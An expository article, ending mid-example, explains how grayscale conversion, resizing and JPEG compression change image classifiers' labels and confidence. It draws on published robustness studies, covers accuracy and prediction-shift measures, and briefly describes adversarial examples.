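# How image classifiers respond to grayscale conversion, resizing and compression

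## What the transformations do to an image, and how a classifier's reaction is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat" or "teapot", from a fixed list. Most classifiers now in use are deep neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose parameters engineers have tuned on a large collection of labelled photographs. Pictures have usually been altered before they reach a classifier. Phones compress them, websites shrink them, and office scanners often remove the colour.

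A classifier that labels a photograph of a cat "cat" may still do so after someone saves the photograph again as a much smaller JPEG file. The two pictures look alike to a person, but compression has changed many of the pixel values, which are all the classifier has to work on. How much can an image change in this way before the label changes, and how much does the classifier's confidence change before then? The question also matters for security, because images that an attacker has altered to force a wrong label often lose that label when they are compressed.

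In this field, a transformation is an ordinary change to a whole image, made without regard to the classifier. It is moderate if a person can still easily name the object afterwards, though it may not be possible to draw a sharp boundary. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) use only changes that could occur in realistic photography and that leave the content unchanged, but they concede that they identify these by intuition rather than by a principled definition. A claim that a classifier tolerates "compression" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the compression setting.

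### Grayscale conversion

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, ordinarily whole numbers from 0 to 255. Grayscale conversion replaces the three with a single weighted sum, which engineers call luma:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights come from *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), an International Telecommunication Union standard for coding video. They are unequal because green light looks brighter to people than the same amount of red, and much brighter than the same amount of blue. They add up to 1, so white and gray pixels keep their values. Studio video fits luma into 220 of the 256 levels to leave working margins. *JPEG File Interchange Format*, a specification for JPEG files, uses the same weights but spreads luma over the full range. The documentation of *transform_rgb_to_grayscale*, a function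 in a library for training classifiers, also lists these weights, as 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140.

Grayscale conversion removes any difference in colour that is not also a difference in brightness. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), has a luma of 0.299 × 255, or about 76.2. A dark green, (0, 130, 0), has a luma of 0.587 × 130, or about 76.3. Both round to 76, so a pure red berry on a leaf of exactly that green disappears. A yellow flower against deep blue stays clearly visible, because pure yellow converts to 226 and pure blue to 29. On average, about 65,000 colours share each gray level, but an outline survives wherever the brightness differs on its two sides.

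A classifier trained on colour photographs takes three numbers per pixel, so experimenters usually copy the gray value into all three channels. This keeps the size and layout of the input unchanged.

### Resizing

To resize an image, software lays a new grid over the old one and calculates each new pixel's value from the old pixels near it, a process called interpolation. The crudest method copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation, a common and smoother method, takes a weighted average of the four old pixels around the new position. For example, a new pixel that falls a quarter of the way along a row from a pixel with value 100 to one with value 200 gets the value 125. Enlarging an image this way adds pixels but no detail.

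Programs need to smooth an image before shrinking it to avoid false patterns, which engineers call aliasing. For example, if a picture has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and a program halves the width by keeping every second column, the result is solid black or solid white, depending on which column the program kept first. Smoothing first turns the stripes into an even mid-gray. The ITU similarly requires video equipment to filter out the finest variation in the colour signals before dropping half their samples. Image libraries differ in whether they smooth by default, so classifiers in two experiments with "half-size" images may have received rather different pixels.

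Many classifiers accept images of only one size, so experiments usually involve some resizing. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, resized photographs of various sizes to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, before classifying them. If the original was 896 pixels on a side, each new pixel replaces a square of sixteen, and an object 40 pixels wide shrinks to 10, so small objects can get lost. An experimenter who tests shrinking by reducing an image from 224 pixels to 112 has to enlarge it again for such a classifier, so the test measures the reaction to a blurred image of the usual size.

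"Scaling" can also mean zooming. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, define it as multiplying the coordinates of every pixel by a factor s, which zooms in when s is above 1 and out when s is below 1. If the frame keeps its size, zooming in pushes the margins of the picture out of it, so the transformation involves cropping as well as interpolation.

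### JPEG compression and bit depth

JPEG compression has several steps, and they do not all lose information.

The encoder first converts the colours into luma, computed with the formula above, and two colour-difference channels that record how far blue and red depart from luma. The JPEG standard published by ITU allows each channel to have its own resolution, and encoders commonly store the colour-difference channels at a lower resolution because the eye sees fine detail in brightness better than in colour. If both of these channels have half as many samples per line, the image needs an average of two numbers per pixel instead of three.

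Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 samples, repeating the last row or column where a block at the edge is incomplete. A luma channel of 224 by 224 makes 784 blocks. The encoder subtracts 128 from every sample, to centre the values on zero, and applies a cosine transform to each block:

S(v,u) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(y,x) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here s(y,x) is the sample in row y and column x, the sum runs over all 64 samples, u and v go from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. The formula expresses the block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, and each coefficient S(v,u) is the amount of one pattern. S(0,0) is eight times the average of the block. Coefficients with low values of u and v measure slow changes across the block, such as the shading of a wall, and those with high values measure fine texture, such as fur. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph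 tend to be similar, so most of the fine-texture coefficients are already close to zero. The transform is reversible apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

The loss comes from rounding. Each coefficient S has a step size Q. The encoder stores round(S/Q), and the decoder multiplies the stored number by Q. If a coefficient is 23 and the step is 16, 23/16 is about 1.44, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores 16. With a step of 80, 23/80 is about 0.29, which rounds to 0, and the block loses that pattern. Rounding shifts a coefficient by at most half a step, so coarse steps remove weak patterns and leave strong ones roughly unchanged. The decoder then reverses the transform and adds back the 128.

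The standard provides only example tables of rounding steps. According to ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the standard, these tables are based on experiments on human perception and do not necessarily suit any particular application. They therefore round least where the human eye is most sensitive, but a classifier may not be sensitive in the same places. Users usually choose a quality number, and the encoder scales its tables to match. The manual page that Arch Linux distributes for one encoder gives a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with a default of 75. The number is not a percentage, and two encoders with different tables can apply different steps at the same quality number.

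Bit-depth reduction is much simpler. It rounds the pixel values themselves. An ordinary image spends 8 bits on each colour value, which allows 256 levels, and i bits allow 2^i. Xu and colleagues put the pixel value x on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute

x′ = round(x × (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

At 4 bits, 2^i − 1 is 15. A value of 200 out of 255 is about 0.784. Multiplying this by 15 gives 11.76, which rounds to 12, and 12/15 corresponds to 204 on the 255 scale. Every value from 196 to 212 becomes 204. Xu and colleagues found 4-bit colour photographs hard to tell from the originals by eye, with visible losses at lower bit depths. At 1 bit per channel, only eight colours remain.

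### From pixels to a label and a confidence

The last stage of a classifier turns a list of raw scores, one for each class, into probabilities. Bahat and colleagues write Z_c(x) for the score of class c on image x. The softmax function then gives

F_c(x) = exp(Z_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(Z_k(x))

so that every output lies between 0 and 1 and the outputs add up to 1. With three classes, cat, dog and fox, scores of 5.0, 2.3 and 1.9 become about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The label is the class with the largest output, here "cat", and the confidence is that output, 0.90.

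The softmax formula does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.90 means a 90% chance that the animal is a cat. Its general form divides all scores by a number T, the temperature, which is normally 1. Setting T to 2 in the example lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.68 but leaves the label and the ranking unchanged. Confidence has to be compared with the actual rate of correct answers for each classifier. Xu and colleagues reported both figures for three classifiers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the class with the largest output is the correct one.

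| Image collection | Contents | Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, 10 classes | 7-layer network | 99.43% | 99.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour images, 32 × 32, 10 classes | DenseNet | 94.84% | 92.15% |
| ImageNet | photographs, resized to 224 × 224, 1,000 classes | MobileNet | 68.36% | 75.48% |

Average confidence and accuracy are nearly equal on the digits. On ImageNet, MobileNet's average confidence is seven points higher than its accuracy. MobileNet is a small network designed for phones, so a larger one may behave differently.

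### Three ways to measure the reaction

The most familiar measure is accuracy on a test set, computed once on the original images and once on the transformed ones. It requires the correct label for each image, and it shows only the net change. Suppose a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 photographs right. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong and 40 of the other 300 right. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, although the classifier's label has changed for at least 90 images.

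Counting label changes image by image reveals those 90. The experimenter compares the top class before and after the transformation and does not need to know which class is correct. However, a classifier whose labels rarely change is not necessarily accurate, since a program that outputs "cat" for every picture never changes a label. The count also does not measure how much the scores change. If a classifier with two classes moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), that counts as a label change even though the scores are almost the same. A move from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.55, 0.45) is not counted, although the margin between the classes falls from 0.90 to 0.10.

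Prediction shift is the distance between the two complete lists of output probabilities, and it registers both of these cases in proportion. Xu and colleagues use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences:

L1 = Σ_c |F_c(x) − F_c(t(x))|

where t(x) is the transformed image. It runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, when all the probability has moved from one class to another. Bahat and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues too, prefer the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

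D = Σ_c F_c(x) × log(F_c(x) / F_c(t(x)))

This is the average logarithm of the ratio of old to new probability, weighted by the old probabilities. It is also 0 for identical outputs, but it has no upper limit, and it grows very large when the transformation removes nearly all the probability from a class that had a lot of it.

In the cat example, the original output is (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). After mild compression, it might be (0.84, 0.09, 0.07). The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, so the L1 distance is 0.12, and the divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.015. If the output instead moved to (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), the label would change to "dog", the L1 distance would be 0.75 + 0.74 + 0.01 = 1.50, and the divergence would be about 1.45.

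The second shift is about twelve times the first in L1 distance but more than ninety times in divergence, because for small shifts the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. The divergence is also not symmetric. Swapping the two outputs in the second case changes it from 1.45 to 1.81. A threshold or an average from a study that used one measure therefore can't be compared directly with one from a study that used the other. The choice of measure seems to be partly for convenience. Xu and colleagues leave open whether another distance would work better than theirs, and Bahat and colleagues report that several alternatives behave much like the divergence. Both groups treat a large shift as a warning sign.

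### Adversarial examples

The alarm is meant for adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. In the usual definition, which Xu and colleagues follow, the attacker starts from an image that the classifier gets right and may alter it only within a fixed limit, used as a proxy for changes a person would not notice. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. An image that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier is benign, and it remains benign after ordinary compression or resizing.

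Three attacks recur in this research. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole image in one quick step to produce any wrong label. The basic iterative method (BIM) does the same in many small steps, which makes it stronger for the same limit on the size of the change. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, usually towards a chosen label, and takes far longer. Its different versions measure the size of the change by the largest alteration to any pixel value, by the overall (Euclidean) distance, or by the number of pixels altered.

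Xu and colleagues ran the attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs that MobileNet classified correctly. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image and succeeded on 99%, and BIM took 0.2 seconds and succeeded on all of them. The Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner took 20 to 30 seconds and reached the target label on 90 to 97%, but it changed the images less overall than the other two. Mean confidence in the wrong label was 64% for FGSM, about 76% for Carlini-Wagner and 99.7% for BIM. They tuned the attacks for high confidence where they could, so these values are not typical of every attacker. MobileNet's mean confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs was about 75%, so high confidence is not evidence that an image is benign.

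## Accuracy tests at increasing strengths of compression, colour loss and shrinking

One way to find a classifier's tolerance is to apply a single transformation to a labelled test set at increasing strengths and record the accuracy at each. The strength at which accuracy starts to fall is a rough limit. It applies only to that classifier, those images and that way of preparing them, and published experiments differ in all three.

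### JPEG compression

*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, to test four networks that other groups had trained. One was the Caffe Reference Model, a version of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The others were VGG-CNN-S, which has a similar layout, and the deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

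In preliminary runs, accuracy did not fall significantly between JPEG quality 100 and 20, so the tests concentrated on the range from 20 down to 2, in steps of 2. All four networks stayed accurate until the quality dropped below 10. With JPEG2000, a later format that uses a different transform, accuracy also fell only under heavy compression.

Blur and noise lowered accuracy far more, and even moderate blur had a large effect. In one example, the network mislabelled a Persian cat as a "toy poodle" after a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, but still labelled a JPEG-compressed copy correctly. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the pixel values reduced average accuracy to below 20%, although people could still recognise the objects easily. Dodge and Karam suspect that blur removes textures the networks depend on.

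The tests also measured confidence, though only for a few photographs. The softmax output for the correct class fell as image quality fell, for every network and every kind of damage. A few examples can't establish how large the fall usually is, though some loss of confidence is expected before the label changes.

Two years later, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *DeepN-JPEG*. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs saved at quality 100 and tested it at quality 100, 50 and 20. At quality 20, the files were about a fifth of their original size and accuracy was about 9% lower. They note that this loss is roughly equal to the gain from moving from AlexNet to the 22-layer GoogLeNet.

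Quality 20 barely reduces accuracy in one paper but reduces it substantially in the other. The network can't explain the difference, because the Caffe Reference Model is a version of AlexNet. Both groups seem to have used the same family of encoder, so their quality numbers should be comparable. Neither paper discusses the other, so the explanation has to come from their set-ups.

Training is one possible explanation. A network trained only on images saved at quality 100 has had very little exposure to compression damage, so test images at quality 20 are unfamiliar as well as less detailed. Dodge and Karam used public networks, whose training images had not been re-saved for the study. Liu, Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training on compressed images and testing at quality 100, and accuracy still dropped by about 5% at the strongest compression setting. They infer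 that the network had learned fewer features from the compressed images. The result also shows that a mismatch between training and test images can reduce accuracy even when the test images have lost no detail.

The studies may also differ in the size of the images they compressed. Liu, Liu and colleagues kept the photographs at their original scale. Dodge and Karam do not state whether they compressed the photographs before or after reducing them to the networks' input size. Shrinking a large photograph after compressing it averages away part of the rounding error, which would make the compression look milder.

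The two groups also had different standards for what counts as a loss. Dodge and Karam give no number or curve with their remark about quality 100 to 20, and a drop of a few points looks small beside the effects of blur and noise. Engineers who want to save storage without losing accuracy would consider the same drop a failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues were also presenting their own encoder as an improvement on ordinary JPEG. The two papers are compatible if, for some set-ups, accuracy begins to slip well above quality 20 and falls steeply below 10.

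For a finer test of compression strength, their work on the new encoder ranked the 64 coefficients of a JPEG block by how much they vary across ImageNet, then raised the rounding steps of one group at a time while keeping all the others at 1. Accuracy began to fall once the step exceeded 5 for the six most variable coefficients, while steps of up to 60 for the 36 least variable did not reduce it. A rounding table based on this pattern made files about 3.5 times smaller and kept accuracy close to the original for AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and two versions of ResNet, a later and deeper design.

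That result is slightly at odds with their explanation of the 9% loss, that JPEG discards fine texture that networks need. The least variable coefficients mostly represent fine texture, yet the network didn't need much of their precision. Ordinary JPEG at a low quality setting also rounds the strong, slowly varying coefficients coarsely, which may do more damage. Either way, a single quality number is a crude measure of how much a classifier has lost.

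### Tasks that need more than one label

Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression on the Performance*, tested tasks that require more than the single label per image a classifier gives. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel of a street scene. In object detection, it finds and names each object, and in pose estimation, it locates people's joints. Object detection and pose estimation use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a network finds more of what is there and reports less of what is not.

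| JPEG quality | Segmentation: share of pixels correct | Segmentation: mean accuracy over classes | Object detection | Object detection after retraining | Pose estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.911 | 0.536 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| 75 | 0.909 | 0.530 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.689 |
| 50 | 0.904 | 0.523 | 0.666 | 0.692 | 0.655 |
| 15 | 0.814 | 0.459 | 0.545 | 0.647 | 0.413 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.627 | 0.323 |
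| 5 | 0.782 | 0.364 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 0.098 |

Poyser and colleagues place the significant decline below quality 15, but their figures suggest it starts earlier. Object detection and pose estimation scores both fall slightly at quality 75, and by quality 15 they have fallen by 22.5% and 41.9% respectively. They tested nothing between 50 and 15, so the decline could steepen anywhere in that range.

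Compression harms detection more than it harmed Dodge and Karam's classifiers. Under strong compression, the detector found fewer objects but still correctly named the ones it found, so finding an object among others in a scene seems to fail before naming it does. This may explain the difference, because photographs in classification tests are usually already framed around the object.

Segmentation looks more robust to compression, partly because of how it is scored. When quality drops from 95 to 5, the share of pixels labelled correctly falls by 14%, but the mean accuracy over classes falls by 32%. Large areas such as road make up much of a street scene, so they dominate the pixel score.

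The sharpest contrast was in video, where Poyser and colleagues tested a two-part network for recognising human actions. One part classifies the appearance of frames and the other their motion. They varied the rate factor of H.264, a common video format; a higher rate factor means stronger compression. Raising it from 23 to 25 left the appearance part's accuracy at about 79% but cut the motion part's from 70% to 45%. At 40, the appearance part still reached 75%. Motion has to be worked out from small differences between frames, which may be why light compression spoils it.

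They then retrained each network on images compressed to the same level as the test images. At quality 5, the detector's score rose from 0.187 to 0.559, recovering about 72% of the original loss. Most of the loss at that setting therefore occurred because the detector had not been trained on such compressed images, and only the rest can be attributed to missing detail. But retraining made the action recogniser worse at every rate factor except 50, because the motion part learned almost nothing from compressed video.

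### Grayscale

Grayscale conversion has no scale of strengths, so tests usually compare colour images with gray ones. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested how well AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three people sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, truck and oven. Each person judged 1,280 photographs, some in colour and some in gray. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by a noise pattern to limit how long the brain could keep processing it.

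Accuracy fell by 4.81% on average for the networks and by 1.88% for the people. AlexNet lost more than 7%, and the other two networks depended less on colour. The drop was statistically significant for all three networks but not, on average, for the people. Each network classified seven times as many images as one person did, and a larger sample makes a small drop easier to detect, so this difference in significance is weaker evidence than it seems. Geirhos and colleagues call the networks' loss significant but not dramatic.

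Random noise with a width of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 89.91% to 44.02% and AlexNet's from 70.00% to 19.29%. Human accuracy fell from 80.50% to 75.13%.

The test was also lenient because it had only 16 broad categories. A network that mistook one dog breed for another was still marked correct, so colour could matter more for classes that differ mainly in colour.

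In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, more or less as a side check. They wanted to add noise to gray, low-contrast photographs, and first had to make sure that networks trained mostly on colour images could classify such photographs at all. They tested 88 pretrained networks, including vision transformers, on the same 16 categories in colour, in gray, and in gray with the contrast reduced to 20%.

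Twelve of the 88 networks scored below 50% on the low-contrast gray images. They included AlexNet, several networks built to be small, and three BagNets, which classify an image from small patches. Three others were versions of ResNet-50 strongly trained against adversarial examples. Their low scores are surprising, because training a network to resist tiny deliberate changes might be expected to help it tolerate large non-adversarial ones.

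Subramanian and colleagues describe the change from colour to gray to low-contrast gray as very small for the other 76 networks. These networks all passed the 50% mark, so the description excludes those that did worst. It is still strong evidence that most well-known networks can classify images without colour when the categories are broad.

Normalising the pixel values mattered more than colour. Before an image enters a network, software normally subtracts ImageNet's average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. When Subramanian and colleagues skipped this step, only 20 of the 76 networks scored above 50% on the low-contrast gray images, even before any noise was added. An experimenter who overlooked the missing step could easily mistake these low scores for a failure to recognise gray images.

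Adding the wrong colour to an image can lower accuracy far more than weakening its colour. *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022) tested six networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs overlaid with a partly transparent layer of a single colour. A mid-gray layer, which weakens both colour and contrast, lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 75.87% to 74.86% and ResNet-50's from 85.83% to 81.94%. A pure green layer lowered them to 66.44% and 51.72%. AlexNet again lost the most accuracy, falling from 71.59% to 60.61% under gray and 11.60% under green. The starting scores are suspiciously high, since ResNet-50 usually scores about 77% on ImageNet, so the absolute values should be treated with caution. However, the gap between gray and green is too wide to be explained by which images were selected.

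### Resizing

The results for size are harder to compare because "smaller" can mean three things. The experimenter can give the network a smaller image, shrink an image and then enlarge it again, or make the object fill less of the frame.

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) tested a ResNet-50 trained on images 224 pixels wide on ImageNet photographs of different sizes. This network accepts inputs of any size, so the small photographs did not need to be enlarged again.

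| Width of test image in pixels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 65.4 |
| 224 | 77.0 |
| 256 | 78.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 |

Accuracy drops by nearly 12 points when the width falls from 224 to 128 pixels, and by another 36 points at 64 pixels. Accuracy is highest at 288 pixels, well above the training size.

The reason lies in how engineers prepare training images. To add variety, they cut a random region out of each photograph and enlarge it to 224 pixels, so objects in training look bigger than they did in the photograph. At test time, they use most of the picture. Touvron and colleagues express the resulting ratio of apparent object sizes as

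r_test / r_train = σ × K_image / K_train

Here σ is the width of the random region as a share of the photograph's width, K_image is the width to which the test photograph is scaled before the final crop, and K_train is the training width. Typically, σ varies between 0.28 and 1, and K_image/K_train is about 1.15. The ratio of an object's apparent size in testing to its apparent size in training averages about 0.80, so the object looks about a fifth smaller in testing. Enlarging the test image by a factor of 1/0.80, or 1.25, restores the match, and 1.25 × 224 is 280, close to the best width in the table.

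A second mismatch lowers accuracy on very small and very large inputs. Near its end, ResNet-50 averages each kind of local measurement over a grid, which is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image and 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel one. An average over four positions varies much more than one over 49. Touvron and colleagues found that the share of averages equal to exactly zero rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64, and training had not prepared the final layers for such values. Some of the collapse in accuracy at 64 pixels must therefore come from this averaging, and the rest from the loss of detail. When they adjusted the last layers to a test width of 320, accuracy reached 79.8%, higher than any result in the table.

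Shrinking a photograph to 64 pixels and enlarging it back to 224 blurs the image but keeps the grid at 7 by 7 and the object at the same apparent size, so the figure of 29.4% does not apply. Dodge and Karam proposed blur as a stand-in for small or distant objects photographed at low resolution, and the networks they tested were very sensitive to it. A classifier that tolerates strong JPEG compression may therefore still fail on images that have been shrunk and enlarged again.

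Zooming in also lowers accuracy. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cut between 6 and 60 pixels from the width and height of each photograph and enlarged the remainder to the original size. All six networks lost about a point at the first step. At 60 pixels the losses ranged from 9.5 points for GoogLeNet to 13 for VGG19. The starting scores are again unusually high, and one ResNet value, 88.33% at 18 pixels, is higher than the score on the untouched images and is probably a misprint. The steady decline is compatible with the accuracy Touvron and colleagues gained by enlarging test images, because they did not cut away more of the scene. Hu and Shi removed more of the margins at every step, and with them parts of some objects.

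Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a public test set. It contains the ImageNet validation photographs altered by 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. The kinds of damage include JPEG compression and pixelation, the blocky look of a picture enlarged from too few pixels. Researchers are not supposed to train networks on these kinds of damage, because the set is meant to test how networks cope with damage they have not seen.

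The benchmark's images are all saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its results for noise or pixelation also include the effect of a little compression. A single score averaged over five strengths does not show the strength at which accuracy began to fall. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones, so a tolerance measured on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

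### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Most of the networks above are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare the patches with one another. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests both a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. Accuracy on unattacked images did not fall at JPEG quality 25 but fell sharply at quality 5. The drop therefore starts somewhere in the wide range between those settings, which is roughly where Dodge and Karam found it for much older networks.

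CLIP-type models learn from captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar if the text fits the image. To classify a photograph, the software compares the photograph's embedding with those of short phrases that name the classes. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the particular list of classes.

*LR0.FM* (2025) is a test of such models at low resolution, with images as small as 32 by 32 pixels. It also exposes a flaw in a common way of scoring robustness. The usual score is

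γ = 1 − (A_HR − A_n) / A_HR

where A_HR is the accuracy at high resolution and A_n the accuracy at n pixels. This simplifies to A_n / A_HR, the share of the accuracy that survives. Suppose there are ten classes, so that guessing gives 10%. A model that falls from 80% to 60% gets a score of 0.75. One that falls from 12% to 10% gets 0.83 and appears more robust, though it could hardly classify the images in the first place. *LR0.FM* therefore sets the score to zero when accuracy is close to guessing. The same caution applies to any claim that a model "kept 95% of its accuracy" after compression.

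Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in text, are now commonly used to label images. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) estimates the strongest distortion that makes no noticeable difference to each model, then compresses the images in a question-answering test to that level. JPEG compression below that limit changed none of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, commercial models that newer ones have since replaced.

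The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, was much worse. Its estimated limit allowed heavy compression, with visible blocks and shifted colours, and on average 16% of its answers changed across twelve evaluations. Compression can therefore affect a model's answers even when the model is poor at detecting JPEG damage, as Qwen was.

Even mild JPEG compression can affect results on some questions. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) covers questions about markers drawn on a picture, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. The tests used JPEG quality 70, 80 and 90 as well as a default setting, a range in which people can hardly see differences. Compression alone could change the order of models with nearly equal scores, and the paper recommends a fixed quality setting or a lossless format. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*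 (2025) likewise warns that differences in JPEG compression can make comparisons between models misleading. A shift of a point or two can change a ranking even when it is too small to matter for whether a classifier still works.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) also supports what Poyser and colleagues found by retraining. It divides the performance loss under compression into an information gap, caused by detail the encoder discarded, and a generalization gap, caused by the model's limited training on compressed images. An add-on trained for compressed input improved a small Qwen model's results under heavy compression, and addressing both gaps gave the best results.

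*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) applies a related remedy to a large CLIP model. Further training on 20,000 ImageNet photographs pulled the embeddings of JPEG-compressed copies towards those of the originals. The training also penalised changes to the embeddings of unaltered images, which kept accuracy on those images nearly the same. Without that penalty, the model became more stable but less accurate, so stability and accuracy need to be reported together.

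As of 2026, the old result for moderate compression still seems to hold when a model chooses one label from a list of distinct classes. It is much less reliable for multimodal models answering questions about fine spatial detail, and a limit measured on one such model may be wrong for another.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

Accuracy tests compare a model's output with the correct label. In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) instead compared the output on each compressed image with the output on the original. By their standard, a detector that mistakes a bush for a car in the original should make the same mistake in the compressed copy. They tested an object detector and a segmentation network on 2,126 driving photographs, with JPEG quality from 90 down to 5. No setting met this standard, because the outputs changed even at the mildest settings,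 most of all for small objects.

A classifier's accuracy before and after a transformation gives only a range for the share of images whose label changed. Let a be the accuracy before and b the accuracy after, both between 0 and 1. The share of changed labels must be at least the difference between a and b, because any image that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, has a new label. If a and b add up to at least 1, the share can be as high as 2 − a − b, because at least a + b − 1 of the images must be right both times and any of the others may have changed.

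If a classifier scores 77% both before and after compression, its predictions could have changed on anywhere from 0 to 46% of the images. For most classifiers the share is probably far below 46%, but even a completely flat accuracy curve can't rule that out.

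## Image-by-image tests of stable answers and stable confidence

Comparing a classifier's predictions for each photograph before and after alteration reveals changes that overall accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a classifier gets 770 of 1,000 photographs right before compression. If compression turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 77% even though 8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

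Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort such pairs of predictions into five groups. With some invented numbers for the photographs that were wrong both times, the example becomes:

| Group | Before | After | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 730 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 40 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 40 |
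| Changed error | wrong | wrong, with a different label | 30 |
| Persistent error | wrong | wrong, with the same label | 160 |

The loss of accuracy is the number of harmful flips minus the number of corrections, which is zero here. The number of label changes is the sum of harmful flips, corrections and changed errors, which is 110 images. The 30 changed errors can't affect accuracy, but they would set off any alarm that responds to a changed label.

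### One-pixel shifts and rescalings

The strongest evidence that small changes to an image can disrupt classifiers comes from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They tested six pretrained convolutional networks on pairs of images made from 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. The images in each pair differed by one pixel in position or size, which a person would not notice.

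They made the pairs in four ways. In the first, they cut a random square out of the photograph, as engineers do in training, and then cut a second square one pixel further along the diagonal. In the second, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it in a black frame of the network's input size, and moved it by one pixel. The third was the same, except that they filled the frame with colours blended from the photograph. In the fourth, they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

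VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 changed their label for 5% to 14% of the images with the ordinary crops, and for 11% to 29% with the small photographs shifted in a black frame. For the crops, one version of ResNet-50 changed its label for 6% of the images and another, from a different software package, for 14%, so a network's design doesn't fully determine how stable it is.

Some of these changes could be between two classes with nearly equal probabilities, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. The average change was 3 to 6 percentage points for the crops and 3 to 9 for the black frames. These averages could reflect large changes in a few images and very small changes in most. The paper's examples include several photographs for which the probability of the correct class fell sharply after a one-pixel shift.

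The networks had not trained on pictures of a small photograph in a black frame. About 10% of labels changed when the photograph nearly filled the frame, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels for the two more modern networks in that test.

Azulay and Weiss give two reasons for the instability. The first is a form of aliasing. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so if the image moves by one pixel, the layer's output should simply move along with it. But networks save computation by keeping only some of the positions, usually every second one, and they mostly do this without smoothing first. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, has a small example. Take the row of values

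0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

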